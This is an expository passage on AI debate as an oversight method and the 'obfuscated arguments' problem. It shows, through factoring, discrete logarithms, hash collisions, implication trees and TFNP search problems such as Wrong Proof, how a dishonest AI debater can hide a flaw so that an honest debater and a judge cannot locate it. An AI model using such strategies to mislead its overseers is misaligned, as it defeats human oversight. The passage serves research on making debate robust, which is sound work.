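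Under these conditions, the discrete logarithm gives a dishonest side more protection than factoring does. In the factoring debate, the honest side could win an early choice without effort if the dishonest side put the dividing point in the wrong place. Here the dishonest side can safely use the obvious midpoint, and even the first choice is essentially a guess. There is also no known counterpart to Coppersmith's method for finishing the search once half the bits are known. The best general methods search an interval of *w* exponents in about √*w* steps. An honest side willing to do 2⁴⁰ multiplications could therefore compute about the last 80 choices, but with a 2,048-bit prime more than 1,900 would remain.

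A later theorem extends the idea to one-way functions in general. If *f* is one-to-one, the dishonest side can pick a random set of bit positions and split the inputs by whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. Anyone who could efficiently pick the right group noticeably more than half the time could also efficiently invert *f*.

### Preimages of a hash value

A hash function turns a message of almost any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a US federal standard, produces 256 bits. A preimage of an output is any message that produces it.

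A dishonest side might publish a 256-bit string *y* and claim that it has no SHA-256 preimage among messages of exactly 256 bits. Some outputs may have no such preimage, even though there are as many of these messages as outputs. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, it misses any given output with probability about 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, so the claim has a fair chance of being true.

With messages of 264 bits there are 256 times as many messages as outputs, and the chance that *y* has no preimage falls to *e*^(−256), less than 1 in 10¹¹¹. This is far smaller than the error of up to 1 in 10²⁴ left by forty rounds of the Miller–Rabin test, but the Miller–Rabin bound is proven, while the SHA-256 figure assumes that a fixed, fully specified function behaves randomly. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 reaches every output. The honest side can therefore be extremely confident that the claim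 is false, but can't be certain, as it can with the claims about 3 and RSA-2048.

Someone who chooses a message and then publishes its hash knows that a preimage exists, and can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others of this without revealing the message. Google Quantum AI did something similar in March 2026, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). It withheld its design for a quantum circuit but published a zero-knowledge proof that a circuit with the stated resource requirements existed.

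### Collisions

If the dishonest side instead claims that SHA-256 never gives two different 257-bit messages the same output, counting proves the claim false. There are 2²⁵⁷ such messages and only 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two messages must share an output. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision. The proof makes no assumption about how SHA-256 works.

The dishonest side can split its claim by the leading bits of the two messages. For example, one subclaim might be that no message starting with 0110 collides with a different message starting with 1011. Each choice of subclaim fixes one more bit of one message, so after 514 choices only one pair of messages is left. The judge then hashes both messages and compares the results.

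At least 2²⁵⁶ of this tree's leaves are false, each one a pair that collides. If SHA-256 behaves randomly, almost every large branch contains some of these pairs, so the honest side is very unlikely to go wrong in its first 250 choices. But only about one pair in 2²⁵⁶ collides, so an honest side that guesses the remaining choices will almost certainly end at a pair that doesn't. A dishonest side can therefore use an argument with many flaws, as long as they are a tiny share of its leaves.

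The honest side can search for a collision instead of guessing. A set of *k* messages contains about *k*²/2 pairs, so a collision becomes likely once *k* is around the square root of the number of possible outputs. For the same reason, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. For SHA-256, the search takes about 2¹²⁸ hashes, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would take a machine computing 10²¹ hashes a second around ten billion years. Finding a preimage by trial takes about 2²⁵⁶ hashes.

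For some hash functions, a collision can be used to compute a discrete logarithm. David Chaum, Eugène van Heijst and Birgit Pfitzmann described one in 1991. A small version takes two numbers *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 99, and outputs the remainder of 2^*a* × 3^*b* on division by 101. It has 10,000 inputs and only 100 outputs, so collisions must exist. For example, the inputs (2, 3) and (9, 0) collide because 4 × 27 and 512 both leave remainder 7. Cancelling 2² from both sides shows that 3³ and 2⁷ have the same remainder. If 3 is the remainder of 2^*x*, then 3*x* and 7 must differ by a multiple of 100. The only such *x* up to 100 is 69, which is the discrete logarithm of 3 to base 2. For suitable large primes, anyone who found a collision could work out the discrete logarithm in the same way.

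The counting proof shows that a SHA-256 collision exists, so a very short program that prints one also exists. This is a problem for the theory because it means that an efficient algorithm for finding SHA-256 collisions exists. Phillip Rogaway pointed out in 2006 that a fixed hash function is protected because no human knows such a program. Theorists usually avoid the problem by considering a large family of hash functions and drawing one at random after the attacker has fixed its method. In a debate about SHA-256 itself, the flaw is hard to locate only in the sense that nobody knows how to find it.

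### From SHA-1 to SHA-256

The history of SHA-1 shows how long such a flaw can stay hidden. SHA-1 became a US standard in 1995. Its outputs have a fixed length of 160 bits, so anyone could prove from the beginning that it had collisions, but nobody could name one until 2017.

By then researchers had known for over a decade how to find a collision with less computation than brute force, which takes about 2⁸⁰ hashes. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) dates the first theoretical attack to 2004. It needed about 2⁶⁹ operations. The slides for *Practical Free-Start Collision Attacks on 76-step SHA-1* list an improvement to 2⁶¹ by Marc Stevens in 2013. According to *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, many companies were still slow to replace SHA-1 because an actual collision had seemed impractical for eleven years. The 2017 computation used about 6,500 CPU-years and 100 GPU-years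 and produced two PDF files with the same hash and different visible contents. Until then, an opponent of the claim that SHA-1 had no collisions could not have given a counterexample, but now can produce these two files. Finding preimages is a separate problem, and the slides list no preimage attack on the full function.

Attacks on SHA-256 are at an earlier stage. It processes each block of a message in 64 steps, and researchers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* describes a way to find a collision for 31 steps in 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, raised the practical record to 35 steps. Their follow-up preprint, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (2026), estimates that 36 steps would take about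 2⁵⁸ operations, which is within reach, and that 38 steps would take about 2¹⁰⁴. The 39-step attack in its title works only on SHA-512. An attack that takes 2¹⁰⁴ operations needs less than a ten-millionth of the work of a general collision search, but that is still far too much to run. No published attack comes close to covering all 64 steps.

### When a hard problem becomes easier

A debate about discrete logarithms is more exposed to quantum computers than one about hashes, because Shor's algorithm also finds discrete logarithms. Lov Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for finding preimages, only reduces the search for a SHA-256 preimage from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸.

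Bitcoin uses a version of the discrete logarithm problem in which points on an elliptic curve replace remainders. More than 100 people took part in a public challenge to design a more efficient quantum circuit for a key operation in attacking it. The score was the number of qubits times the number of Toffoli gates, and they cut it by 86 per cent in about two months. The Block notes that this is not an attack. The circuits leave out physical error correction, and no existing quantum computer can break these keys.

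Problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are another source of candidate one-way functions. Cryptographers have based schemes on these problems that they hope will resist quantum computers. Anthropic's paper of 30 November describes an AI-discovered attack on lattice problems that surprised specialists. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Reviewers nevertheless thought it reasonable to expect improvements, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), and Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the long run about the mathematics behind two lattice-based standards.

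A dishonest debater that could no longer use one of these problems could switch to another, so an honest debater would need a method that worked against all of them.

### Planted and unplanted flaws

The dishonest side can plant a flaw whose location it knows by first picking the exponent 69, then computing the remainder 3, and then claiming that no exponent gives 3. This requires only a function that is hard to invert. The result is not an obfuscated argument in Barnes and Christiano's sense, because one debater knows where the flaw is. That knowledge does not help the dishonest side defend its claim, since its opponent chooses the branches. It could even hurt the dishonest side if the honest side can read the dishonest side's internal activations.

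To make a flaw that nobody knows, the dishonest side needs a proof that the flaw exists and a way to set up the problem without learning the answer. In the exponent problem, it can draw *y* at random from 1 to *p* − 1. Each remainder has exactly one exponent, so computing *y* from a random exponent would also give a uniformly random remainder, and nobody can tell from *y* alone whether the flaw was planted. To prove its ignorance, the dishonest side could derive *y* from a public source, such as the digits of π. A SHA-256 collision needs no setup, because the counting proof applies to the existing function.

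The flaw in the Chaum–van Heijst–Pfitzmann hash can be planted or unknown to everyone, including the designer. If the designer chose the exponent 69 and then published 3, the designer can easily produce collisions, such as (0, 1) and (69, 0), which both give 3. If the designer drew 3 at random, the same collisions exist but are no easier for the designer to find than for anyone else. A planted flaw can also become one that nobody knows. For example, a Bitcoin owner's software chooses a private key before computing the public key. If the owner loses the only copy of the private key, it still exists but nobody knows it.

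Planting is not always possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares two problems about a cryptographic hash function. The first is to find an input with a given hash. Someone setting this problem can choose the input first and publish its hash. The second, which resembles Bitcoin mining, is to find a string that gives a prescribed output when hashed together with a given random string. Someone setting this problem cannot start from a solution, because finding even one pair of strings that works is hard. The post suggests that the difference is whether the person setting the problem is free to choose the output.

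## Long arguments in which every step looks plausible

The arguments about factors, exponents and hashes work only for false claims about particular numbers. In an appendix to their report, Barnes and Christiano describe a way to split any false claim, on any subject, into subclaims that each look likely to be true. The method needs only the word "implies", as logicians use it. "P implies Q" is false if P is true and Q is false, and true otherwise, even if P and Q are unrelated.

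### Splitting a claim in two

The dishonest side wants to defend a false claim F. It picks a proposition A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. Then it makes two claims:

- A
- A implies F

Suppose an argument for a false claim F rests on two claims, A and "A implies F". Since F is false, "A implies F" is true exactly when A is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false. An honest side that knows nothing about A can't tell which.

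At the next level, the dishonest side has to defend one of these claims. Call it X. It picks a new proposition B, again as likely to be true as false, and claims:

- B implies X
- (B implies X) implies X

These two claims together imply X, because the longer one says that X follows from the shorter one, "B implies X". If X is true, both claims are true, because every proposition implies a true one. If X is false, exactly one of them is true, and B determines which. When B is true, the shorter claim is false, so the longer one is true. When B is false, the shorter claim is true but X is not, so the longer one is false.

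Suppose the dishonest side uses B to defend A, and a third proposition C to defend "A implies F". This gives four leaves:

| Leaf | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false, B is true |
| (B implies A) implies A | A is false, B is false |
| C implies (A implies F) | A is true, C is true |
| (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) | A is true, C is false |

Exactly one row applies whatever the truth values of A, B and C, so exactly one leaf is false. If the three propositions are unrelated, each leaf has a 1 in 4 chance of being false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also uses an argument with a single false subclaim to explain the obfuscated arguments problem.

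### Why the simpler pair fails

The dishonest side began with the simpler pair "A" and "A implies F". Defending X in the same way, with "B" and "B implies X", works as long as X is false. But if X is true and B is false, the dishonest side has defended a true claim with a false one. This can't happen at the top of the tree, because F is certainly false, but it can happen at every level below.

Each false claim still produces one false subclaim, but each true claim now has a 50% chance of producing one too. If a fraction *p* of the claims at one level are false, the fraction at the next level is on average ¼ + *p*/4, which soon settles at one third. At the tenth level, about 341 of the 1,024 leaves would be false, and an honest side that picked a leaf at random would win about a third of its debates. Half of the leaves would also be bare propositions like B, which look no more likely to be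 true than false.

### The arithmetic of a thousand likely steps

With the right pair, each new level doubles the number of claims and still contains exactly one false claim. After *d* levels, each of the 2^*d* leaves is true with probability 1 − 1/2^*d*. At depth 10, each of the 1,024 leaves is true with probability 99.9 per cent, but the conclusion is certainly false.

Rewriting the claims makes the reason easier to see. "B implies X" means the same as "X is true or B is false", and "(B implies X) implies X" means the same as "X is true or B is true". The dishonest side can also use one proposition for all the claims at a given level, so ten propositions are enough for the whole tree. They are like ten coins that someone has tossed and covered. There are 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, and the claim at each leaf is equivalent to saying that the coins did not land in one particular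 sequence. Any one of these claims is very likely to be true, but they can't all be true, because the coins must have landed in one of the 1,024 sequences.

An ordinary argument can be much stronger than the logic tree even if its steps are no more likely to be true. If 1,000 steps are independent and each is true with probability 99.9 per cent, all of them are true with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The chance that exactly one is false is also about 37 per cent, and the chance that several are is about 26 per cent. The average number of false steps is therefore one, whereas the logic tree always has exactly one.

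If the steps were all true or all false together, the chance that all of them are true would be 99.9 per cent. The judge can therefore infer very little about the argument from the probability of each step without also knowing how the steps depend on one another. However, the chance that at least one step is false can't be greater than the sum of the chances that each is false, so a valid argument for a certainly false conclusion needs at least 1,000 steps if each is 99.9 per cent likely to be true. The logic tree is as short as possible for leaves this plausible.

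The same arithmetic underlies the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, it seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that all of them will. A judge who accepts every step that is at least 99.9 per cent likely, and everything that follows from those steps, can therefore accept a claim that is certainly false.

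Leaves this plausible also make debates hard to score. Suppose a debate reaches a random leaf of the tree, and the honest side says the leaf is 99.9 per cent likely to be true while the dishonest side says 99.99 per cent. The leaf is true in 1,023 debates out of 1,024, so a judge who prefers the figure closer to the outcome nearly always sides with the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with a logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalises confidence in a false claim. With natural logarithms, the honest side scores about 2.3 points more than the dishonest side if the leaf is false and about 0.0009 points less if it is true, for an average advantage of 0.0013 points per debate.

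Barnes and Christiano also asked debaters to assume their opponent's earlier claims were true when giving probabilities. The honest side can then give A a 50 per cent chance of being true, and "A implies F" a zero per cent chance if A is true. This shows that the two claims can't both be true, but not which one is false.

A long list of likely steps can hurt an honest debater too. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a model in which both debaters know every feature of the world and take turns revealing features to a judge, who decides after each has revealed *N*. If the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them, so the true answer wins. If it depends on more, the judge may end up far from the truth. For example, suppose the honest debater correctly claims that 1,000 independent features are all present, and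 the judge initially thinks each is 99.9 per cent likely. The judge then starts out giving the claim a 37 per cent chance, and after the debaters have revealed ten features each, that estimate has risen only to 37.5 per cent. The judge in this model learns only from the revealed features and infers nothing from the opponent's failure to reveal an absent one.

### Settling the propositions in turn

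An honest side that knew which propositions were true could go directly to the false leaf of the logic tree. It would first challenge "A" if A is false or "A implies F" if A is true. Whenever the dishonest side then defended a claim X with a proposition B, the honest side would challenge "B implies X" if B is true and the longer claim if B is false. One wrong choice would put it in a branch where every leaf is true, so it couldn't win.

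To win at depth 10, the honest side therefore has to settle only ten propositions, one at each level along the path to the false leaf. The whole tree contains 1,023 propositions if the dishonest side uses a new one for every claim it splits.

How hard the search is depends entirely on the propositions. If A is "the 400th digit of π is even", the honest side can look it up. Barnes and Christiano require only that each proposition have a 50 per cent chance of being true. A dishonest side could make the search hard by, for example, drawing random remainders modulo a large prime and using propositions such as "the exponent for this remainder lies in the lower half of its range", which nobody knows how to guess noticeably better than chance. The honest side would then have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf.

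Unlike the factoring tree, the logic tree has no leaves that a judge can check. Each leaf is a statement about ten propositions, and a judge can confirm that it is false only by settling all ten. If the debaters can't do this, the judge probably can't either.

In half of the tree, even a judge who knew all ten answers could not decide the debate. Suppose A and C are both true and the honest side correctly challenges "C implies (A implies F)". Given A and C, this leaf is equivalent to F, so the debaters are back at their original question even though they made every choice correctly.

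The formal tree also looks absurd when its propositions have nothing to do with F. Few judges would accept "if this exponent lies in the lower half of its range, the bridge is safe" in an argument about a bridge, although it is true in the logician's sense half of the time. Barnes and Christiano present the tree as a formal example of a method they also describe for ordinary subjects, where the subclaims have to be relevant.

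### A recipe for ordinary subjects

The dishonest side starts with an answer it has to defend, true or not. It looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely if the answer is wrong. If X is the answer and B is a claim equally likely to be true or false, "B implies X" meets this condition. It is certainly true if X is true, and if X is false, it is true only when B is false.

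Barnes and Christiano add two requirements for the subclaim. It must have enough content that the dishonest side could use it to support its answer if the judge wrongly believed it. It must also sound like something an honest debater would say. The dishonest side then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the opponent challenges either of these claims, the dishonest side repeats the process for that claim.

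Suppose both debaters have learned from the traffic records of many cities that closing a certain bridge would lengthen the average journey. The dishonest side says that closing it would shorten the average journey. It claims that most drivers who now use the bridge would switch to the ring road, and that this would make the average journey shorter. If the dishonest side were right about the bridge, its claim about the ring road would probably be true. Since it is wrong, that claim could be true or false. To find out, the honest side would have to work out how thousands of drivers would respond to one another, which it can't do from its general sense of what happens when bridges close.

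The honest side now has to choose whether to challenge the claim about the ring road. If it challenges the claim and the claim is true, the dishonest side has a true statement to defend. If it lets the claim stand and the claim is false, the dishonest side can rely on it for the rest of the debate, for instance to argue that the city centre would be almost empty. If the honest side chooses correctly, the dishonest side is still defending something false, but it can split that claim in the same way and offer another choice. Barnes and Christiano expect that after many rounds the dishonest side will either be defending a truth or have collected enough useful false assumptions to defend its answer easily.

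As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They published argument trees for three of them, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except by looking at every claim, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake. One commenter noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball problem were those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and spread the doubt equally over the parts.

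The same commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws. The reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, and that machine-learning models could master the strategy even if people are not naturally good at it. The three trees are therefore weak evidence about how well the recipe works. Their flaws were not obvious to people who had worked on the questions, but a fresh expert with more time might have found them.

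### Finding one wrong step by halving

An argument can be as long as the logic tree, with as few errors, and still be easy to refute. Suppose two debaters each start with the number 1 and double it 1,024 times, keeping only the remainder on division by 101 after each step. The honest debater gets 5. The dishonest debater makes a mistake at step 700, doubling 51 to get 102 and then subtracting 100 instead of 101. The other 1,023 steps are done correctly, but the error carries through them and the final result is 10.

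The judge does not have to repeat the calculation. The two sides agree about the start and disagree about the end, so the judge asks each for its value at the halfway point. If the values match, the dispute must lie in the second half of the steps. If they differ, the sides have already diverged in the first half. Repeating this ten times leaves a single step:

| Round | Value after step | Honest side | Dishonest side | Steps still in dispute |
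|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 56 | 56 | 513–1024 |
| 2 | 768 | 52 | 3 | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | 36 | 36 | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | 16 | 32 | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | 24 | 24 | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | 92 | 92 | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | 19 | 19 | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | 1 | 2 | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | 76 | 76 | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | 51 | 51 | 700 |

The judge now doubles 51, gets a remainder of 1, and rules for the honest side.

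Both this dispute and the logic tree take ten choices to narrow 1,024 possible places to one. Unlike in the logic tree, the honest side here never has to guess, because it has done the 1,024 doublings once and has its own value to compare at every round.

Lying about its values during the questioning wouldn't help the dishonest side. After every round, there is still an earlier point where the sides agree and a later one where they disagree. The search therefore always ends at a step that both sides start with the same value and finish with different values, so at least one of them got that step wrong.

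*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) proposes this kind of search for a client who pays to have several computers run a program but doesn't trust any of them. The client is sure to get the right answer if at least one computer follows the protocol, and the number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the program's length. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype for Windows programs, tested on commercial cloud servers.

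The state of a real program includes everything in its memory, which may be too much to send in every round. Each computer therefore sends a hash of its state. The method needs a hash function whose collisions are computationally hard to find. Otherwise a dishonest computer could prepare two states with the same hash, appear to agree with the honest one at a halfway point, and later produce whichever state suited it. The hardness protects the honest side here, although a dishonest debater could use the same kind of hardness to hide a flaw in a claim about hashes.

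Developers have adapted the method to blockchains, where a program on the chain acts as the judge. *opML* (2024) applies it to disputes over the output of machine-learning models. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the example of a program that checks whether an item belongs to a batch of 4,096 transactions. The program runs for about two million (2²¹) instructions, so a dispute that repeatedly halves them takes 21 moves per player. The batch is stored as a tree of hashes with twelve levels, and repeatedly halving those levels instead takes only four moves per player.

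*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses refereed delegation to check neural network training. The procedure finds the first training step at which two providers diverge, then the first operation within that step on which they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The providers save their state at intervals and rerun a disputed stretch to recover the states in between. If they save 20 states at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6 per cent of the training.

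Their work also shows how the method can fail when both parties are honest. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. On a machine that keeps 16 digits, adding 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1 in that order gives 1, but adding −10¹⁷ and 1 first gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest providers can end up with different models, and the search would then wrongly identify one of them as being at fault for a harmless difference. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that keeps the order the same across chips. It made training and running a model with a billion parameters about 60 per cent slower on the chip they tested.

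### When the honest side can't recompute the middle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use halving in one of their protocols for doubly-efficient debate. One debater states what the computation looked like halfway through, and the other chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the chosen half until only one step is left for the judge to check. The honest debater can always choose correctly because it has run the computation itself.

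In a computation like this, no question about an intermediate state is harder than the original question, because anyone who computes the final state also computes every earlier one. An obfuscated argument lacks this property. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their work on prover-estimator debate, describe the dishonest side as splitting an easy question into hard subclaims. For example, the quick test that shows RSA-2048 is composite doesn't determine whether it has a factor in the lower half of the range.

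The dishonest side could also present its case for primality as a program that tries every possible divisor in order and reports that it found none. The judge could then ask both sides whether the program had found a factor by the halfway point. The honest side would know how to get the answer, but it can neither factor the number nor run the program that far.

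## Locating a flaw as a search problem

In the debates about factors, exponents and hashes, the honest side knows that a false leaf exists and could recognise one, but has no quick way to find one. Complexity theorists call such a task a total search problem. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class of these problems, TFNP, in 1991. Results about TFNP show which assumptions a dishonest side can rely on to hide a flaw.

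### Total search problems

Each problem in TFNP has a checker that takes an instance *x* and a proposed solution *y* and accepts or rejects *y* in time polynomial in the length of *x*. The task is to find a *y* that the checker accepts. The problem is called total because every *x* has at least one such *y*. An example is finding the prime factors of a whole number greater than 1. The factors always exist, but finding them can be hard.

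Locating a false leaf of an argument tree is a problem of this kind if a short description fixes the whole tree, the judge can check any leaf quickly, and at least one leaf is certain to be false. The instance is the description, and a solution is the position of a false leaf. In the primality tree, the instance is N and a solution is a divisor. If N is prime, the tree has no false leaf, but the checker can recognise primes quickly and accept any answer for them.

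The logic tree built from covered coins doesn't qualify in general, because a judge may be unable to check its leaves.

Conversely, every hard problem in TFNP gives the dishonest side an argument whose flaw is hard to locate. Given an instance whose solutions have *m* bits, the dishonest side claims that the instance has no solution, then splits this claim by the first bit of the solution, the second bit, and so on. After *m* choices only one candidate *y* is left, and the judge runs the checker on it. The honest side knows from the start that the claim is false, because every instance has a solution. But as with factoring, a fast strategy that always let the honest side win would also solve the search problem.

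### Why these problems are unlikely to be NP-hard

Researchers usually argue that a problem is hard by showing that it is NP-hard. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every question in NP. One of the hardest questions in NP is whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. A satisfying assignment is a short proof that the answer is "yes". No known kind of short proof works for every formula whose answer is "no".

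Megiddo and Papadimitriou showed that a total search problem, in which every instance has a solution, can't be NP-hard unless every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. *The Journey from NP to TFNP Hardness* (Hubáček, Naor and Yogev, 2016) gives the argument in a footnote. Suppose a fast algorithm could turn any formula into an instance of a total search problem, so that every solution of the instance revealed whether the formula was satisfiable. The instance made from an unsatisfiable formula would also have a solution, and that solution would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. A checker could repeat the translation, confirm the solution and read off the answer.

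Every "no" would then have a short proof too, so NP would equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most theorists believe the two classes differ. Letting the translation make random choices would not easily avoid the difficulty, because Mohammad Mahmoody and David Xiao showed that a randomised translation would settle another major open question about satisfiability.

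Flaws may be hard to find despite this result, just as factoring can be hard without being NP-hard. Evidence of that hardness has to come from something other than NP-hardness, so theorists have compared total search problems with one another and derived the problems' hardness from cryptographic assumptions.

### A short program for a very long proof

In *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions*, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2017) define a search problem called Wrong Proof, which closely resembles the task of an honest debater. It uses a consistent formal proof system, meaning that no valid proof in it ends in a contradiction, and a computer can check each line of a proof quickly.

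An instance is a circuit with *n* input bits, which can be thought of as a short program that describes a proof with 2^*n* lines. Given a line number, the circuit outputs the statement on that line and the numbers of the earlier lines that the statement is supposed to follow from. The last two lines contradict each other, for example by stating A and "not A". The task is to find a line that does not follow from the earlier lines the circuit lists for it.

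An invalid line must exist, because otherwise the system would have proved a contradiction. Checking a proposed answer is easy. The checker runs the circuit on that line and the lines it cites, then compares them with the system's rules. Wrong Proof is therefore in TFNP. But with *n* = 100 the proof has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ lines, far too many to check one by one.

The difficulty comes entirely from the short description. Fleming, Grosser and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Reductions in TFNP* that when the input contains the whole proof, a computer can find the error in polynomial time by testing each step, as in the rule of *L* checks.

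Jan Krajíček, who introduced the study of proofs generated by circuits, paired each circuit with a certificate, a short proof that every line the circuit generates is valid. If the certificate's proof system is sound, a dishonest side could not supply one for an argument that ends in a contradiction. An honest side with a long argument might be able to, but nobody knows a general way to find these certificates, and a correct long proof might not have a short certificate.

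### Search problems that reduce to Wrong Proof

One search problem reduces to another if a fast procedure turns its instances into instances of the other problem, and any solution found there can quickly be turned back. Theorists sort total search problems into classes by the principle that guarantees a solution. Goldberg and Papadimitriou show that five of the main classes reduce to Wrong Proof:

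| Class | Principle that guarantees a solution |
|---|---|
| PPP | If there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons share a hole |
| PPA | A finite graph with one node of odd degree has another |
| PPAD | A finite directed graph with one unbalanced node has another |
| PPADS | A finite directed graph with one unbalanced node has another that is unbalanced in the opposite direction |
| PLS | A finite directed graph without cycles has a node with no outgoing edges |

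The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet there, and a node of a directed graph is unbalanced if different numbers of edges enter and leave it. In all five classes, a circuit describes an exponentially large graph or function. PPAD includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and PLS includes searches that improve a solution until no small change makes it better.

Factoring doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the only known reductions from it to PPP and PPA are randomized. But other work in logic implies that factoring also reduces to Wrong Proof. Goldberg and Papadimitriou don't claim that every problem in TFNP reduces to Wrong Proof, and theorists strongly doubt that TFNP contains any problem to which all the others reduce.

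A similar problem, Frege Consistency, uses an ordinary system of propositional logic. The solver has to find an error in a supposed derivation of a contradiction. In *How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP* (2024), the solver can query the derivation instead of reading it from beginning to end.

### Turning a pigeonhole search into a flawed proof

Goldberg and Papadimitriou's reduction from the pigeonhole problem shows how finding any error in a long proof can solve a hard search problem. Suppose a circuit computes a function *f* that maps each integer from 1 to 2^*n* to an integer between 1 and 2^*n* − 1. Two inputs must have the same output, and the task is to find such a collision. The reduction builds a valid proof that *f* has a collision and a flawed proof that it has none.

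The valid proof shrinks the function one input at a time. Each stage starts with a function from {1, …, *i*} to {1, …, *i* − 1}. It removes input *i* and output *i* − 1. Any remaining input that mapped to *i* − 1 now maps to the removed input's output, or to *i* − 2 if that output was also *i* − 1.

A function with five inputs and four outputs is enough to show the steps:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
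|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After dropping input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| After dropping input 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | | |
| After dropping input 3 | 1 | 1 | | | |

The last function has two inputs and one output, so inputs 1 and 2 collide. The proof then works back up the table. With three inputs, 1 and 2 still collide, because both give 2. With four inputs, they give 3 and 2, so they no longer collide. But input 1 changed only because it had the forbidden output 3, and the dropped input 4 had that output too. Inputs 1 and 4 therefore collide, both here and in the original function.

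A simpler rule would replace every forbidden output by the next lower number, but this can create collisions that don't lead to one in the original function. In the first step it would change the output of input 2 from 4 to 3, so that inputs 1 and 2 would collide, although no two of inputs 1, 2 and 5 collide in the original function. Under Goldberg and Papadimitriou's rule, a collision at one stage always yields a collision at the stage before.

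The flawed proof has one step for each pair of inputs, in order. Each step contains a gate-by-gate evaluation of the circuit on that pair and the claim that the pair is not a collision. Combined with the previous steps, this claim implies that no pair so far is a collision. The example has 25 ordered pairs, including those that repeat an input, and the only errors are in the steps for (1, 4) and (4, 1).

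The two proofs together form an instance of Wrong Proof, since one concludes that *f* has a collision and the other concludes that it does not. Every invalid line is in the flawed proof and concerns a pair of inputs that does collide, so finding such a line also means finding a collision. Both proofs are exponentially long because *f* has 2^*n* possible inputs, but a small circuit can generate any given line of either proof.

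In a debate about hash collisions, the dishonest side uses only the flawed proof, arranged as a tree so that a dispute takes few moves. The honest side knows the proof has a flaw because it knows the pigeonhole principle. In Wrong Proof, the instance itself shows that a flaw exists, because even someone who has never heard of the principle can see the contradiction.

This difference helps explain the limit that Megiddo and Papadimitriou found. A small circuit can generate a flawed proof that any satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable, with errors only at satisfying assignments. To guarantee an error, someone would also have to prove that the formula is satisfiable without giving a satisfying assignment. Goldberg and Papadimitriou point out that no general construction can do this unless NP equals coNP. The construction works for pigeonhole problems because the pigeonhole principle supplies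 the missing proof that a solution exists. The reductions for PPA and PLS similarly use the principles behind those classes.

### Proofs that are too short to be right

An argument with a true conclusion can also be guaranteed to contain an error. If every proof of a statement has at least a million lines, a supposed proof with a thousand lines must be wrong. Li, Li and Ren study the task of finding the error, which they call a refuter problem, in *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024), later retitled *Finding Bugs in Short Proofs*.

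They work with resolution, a simple proof system that underlies many automated theorem provers. Each line is a clause, which is a list of statements joined by "or". From "*C* or *p*" and "*D* or not *p*", resolution derives "*C* or *D*". To prove the pigeonhole principle for two pigeons and one hole, it starts with three clauses:

- Pigeon 1 is in the hole.
- Pigeon 2 is in the hole.
- Pigeon 1 is not in the hole, or pigeon 2 is not in the hole.

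Combining the first and last clauses gives "pigeon 2 is not in the hole", which contradicts the other clause. The proof takes two steps.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle, for *n* + 1 pigeons and *n* holes, grows exponentially with *n*. Any supposed resolution proof shorter than his bound must therefore contain an invalid step, even though the principle is true. In a debate, the dishonest side would falsely claim that the short proof is valid.

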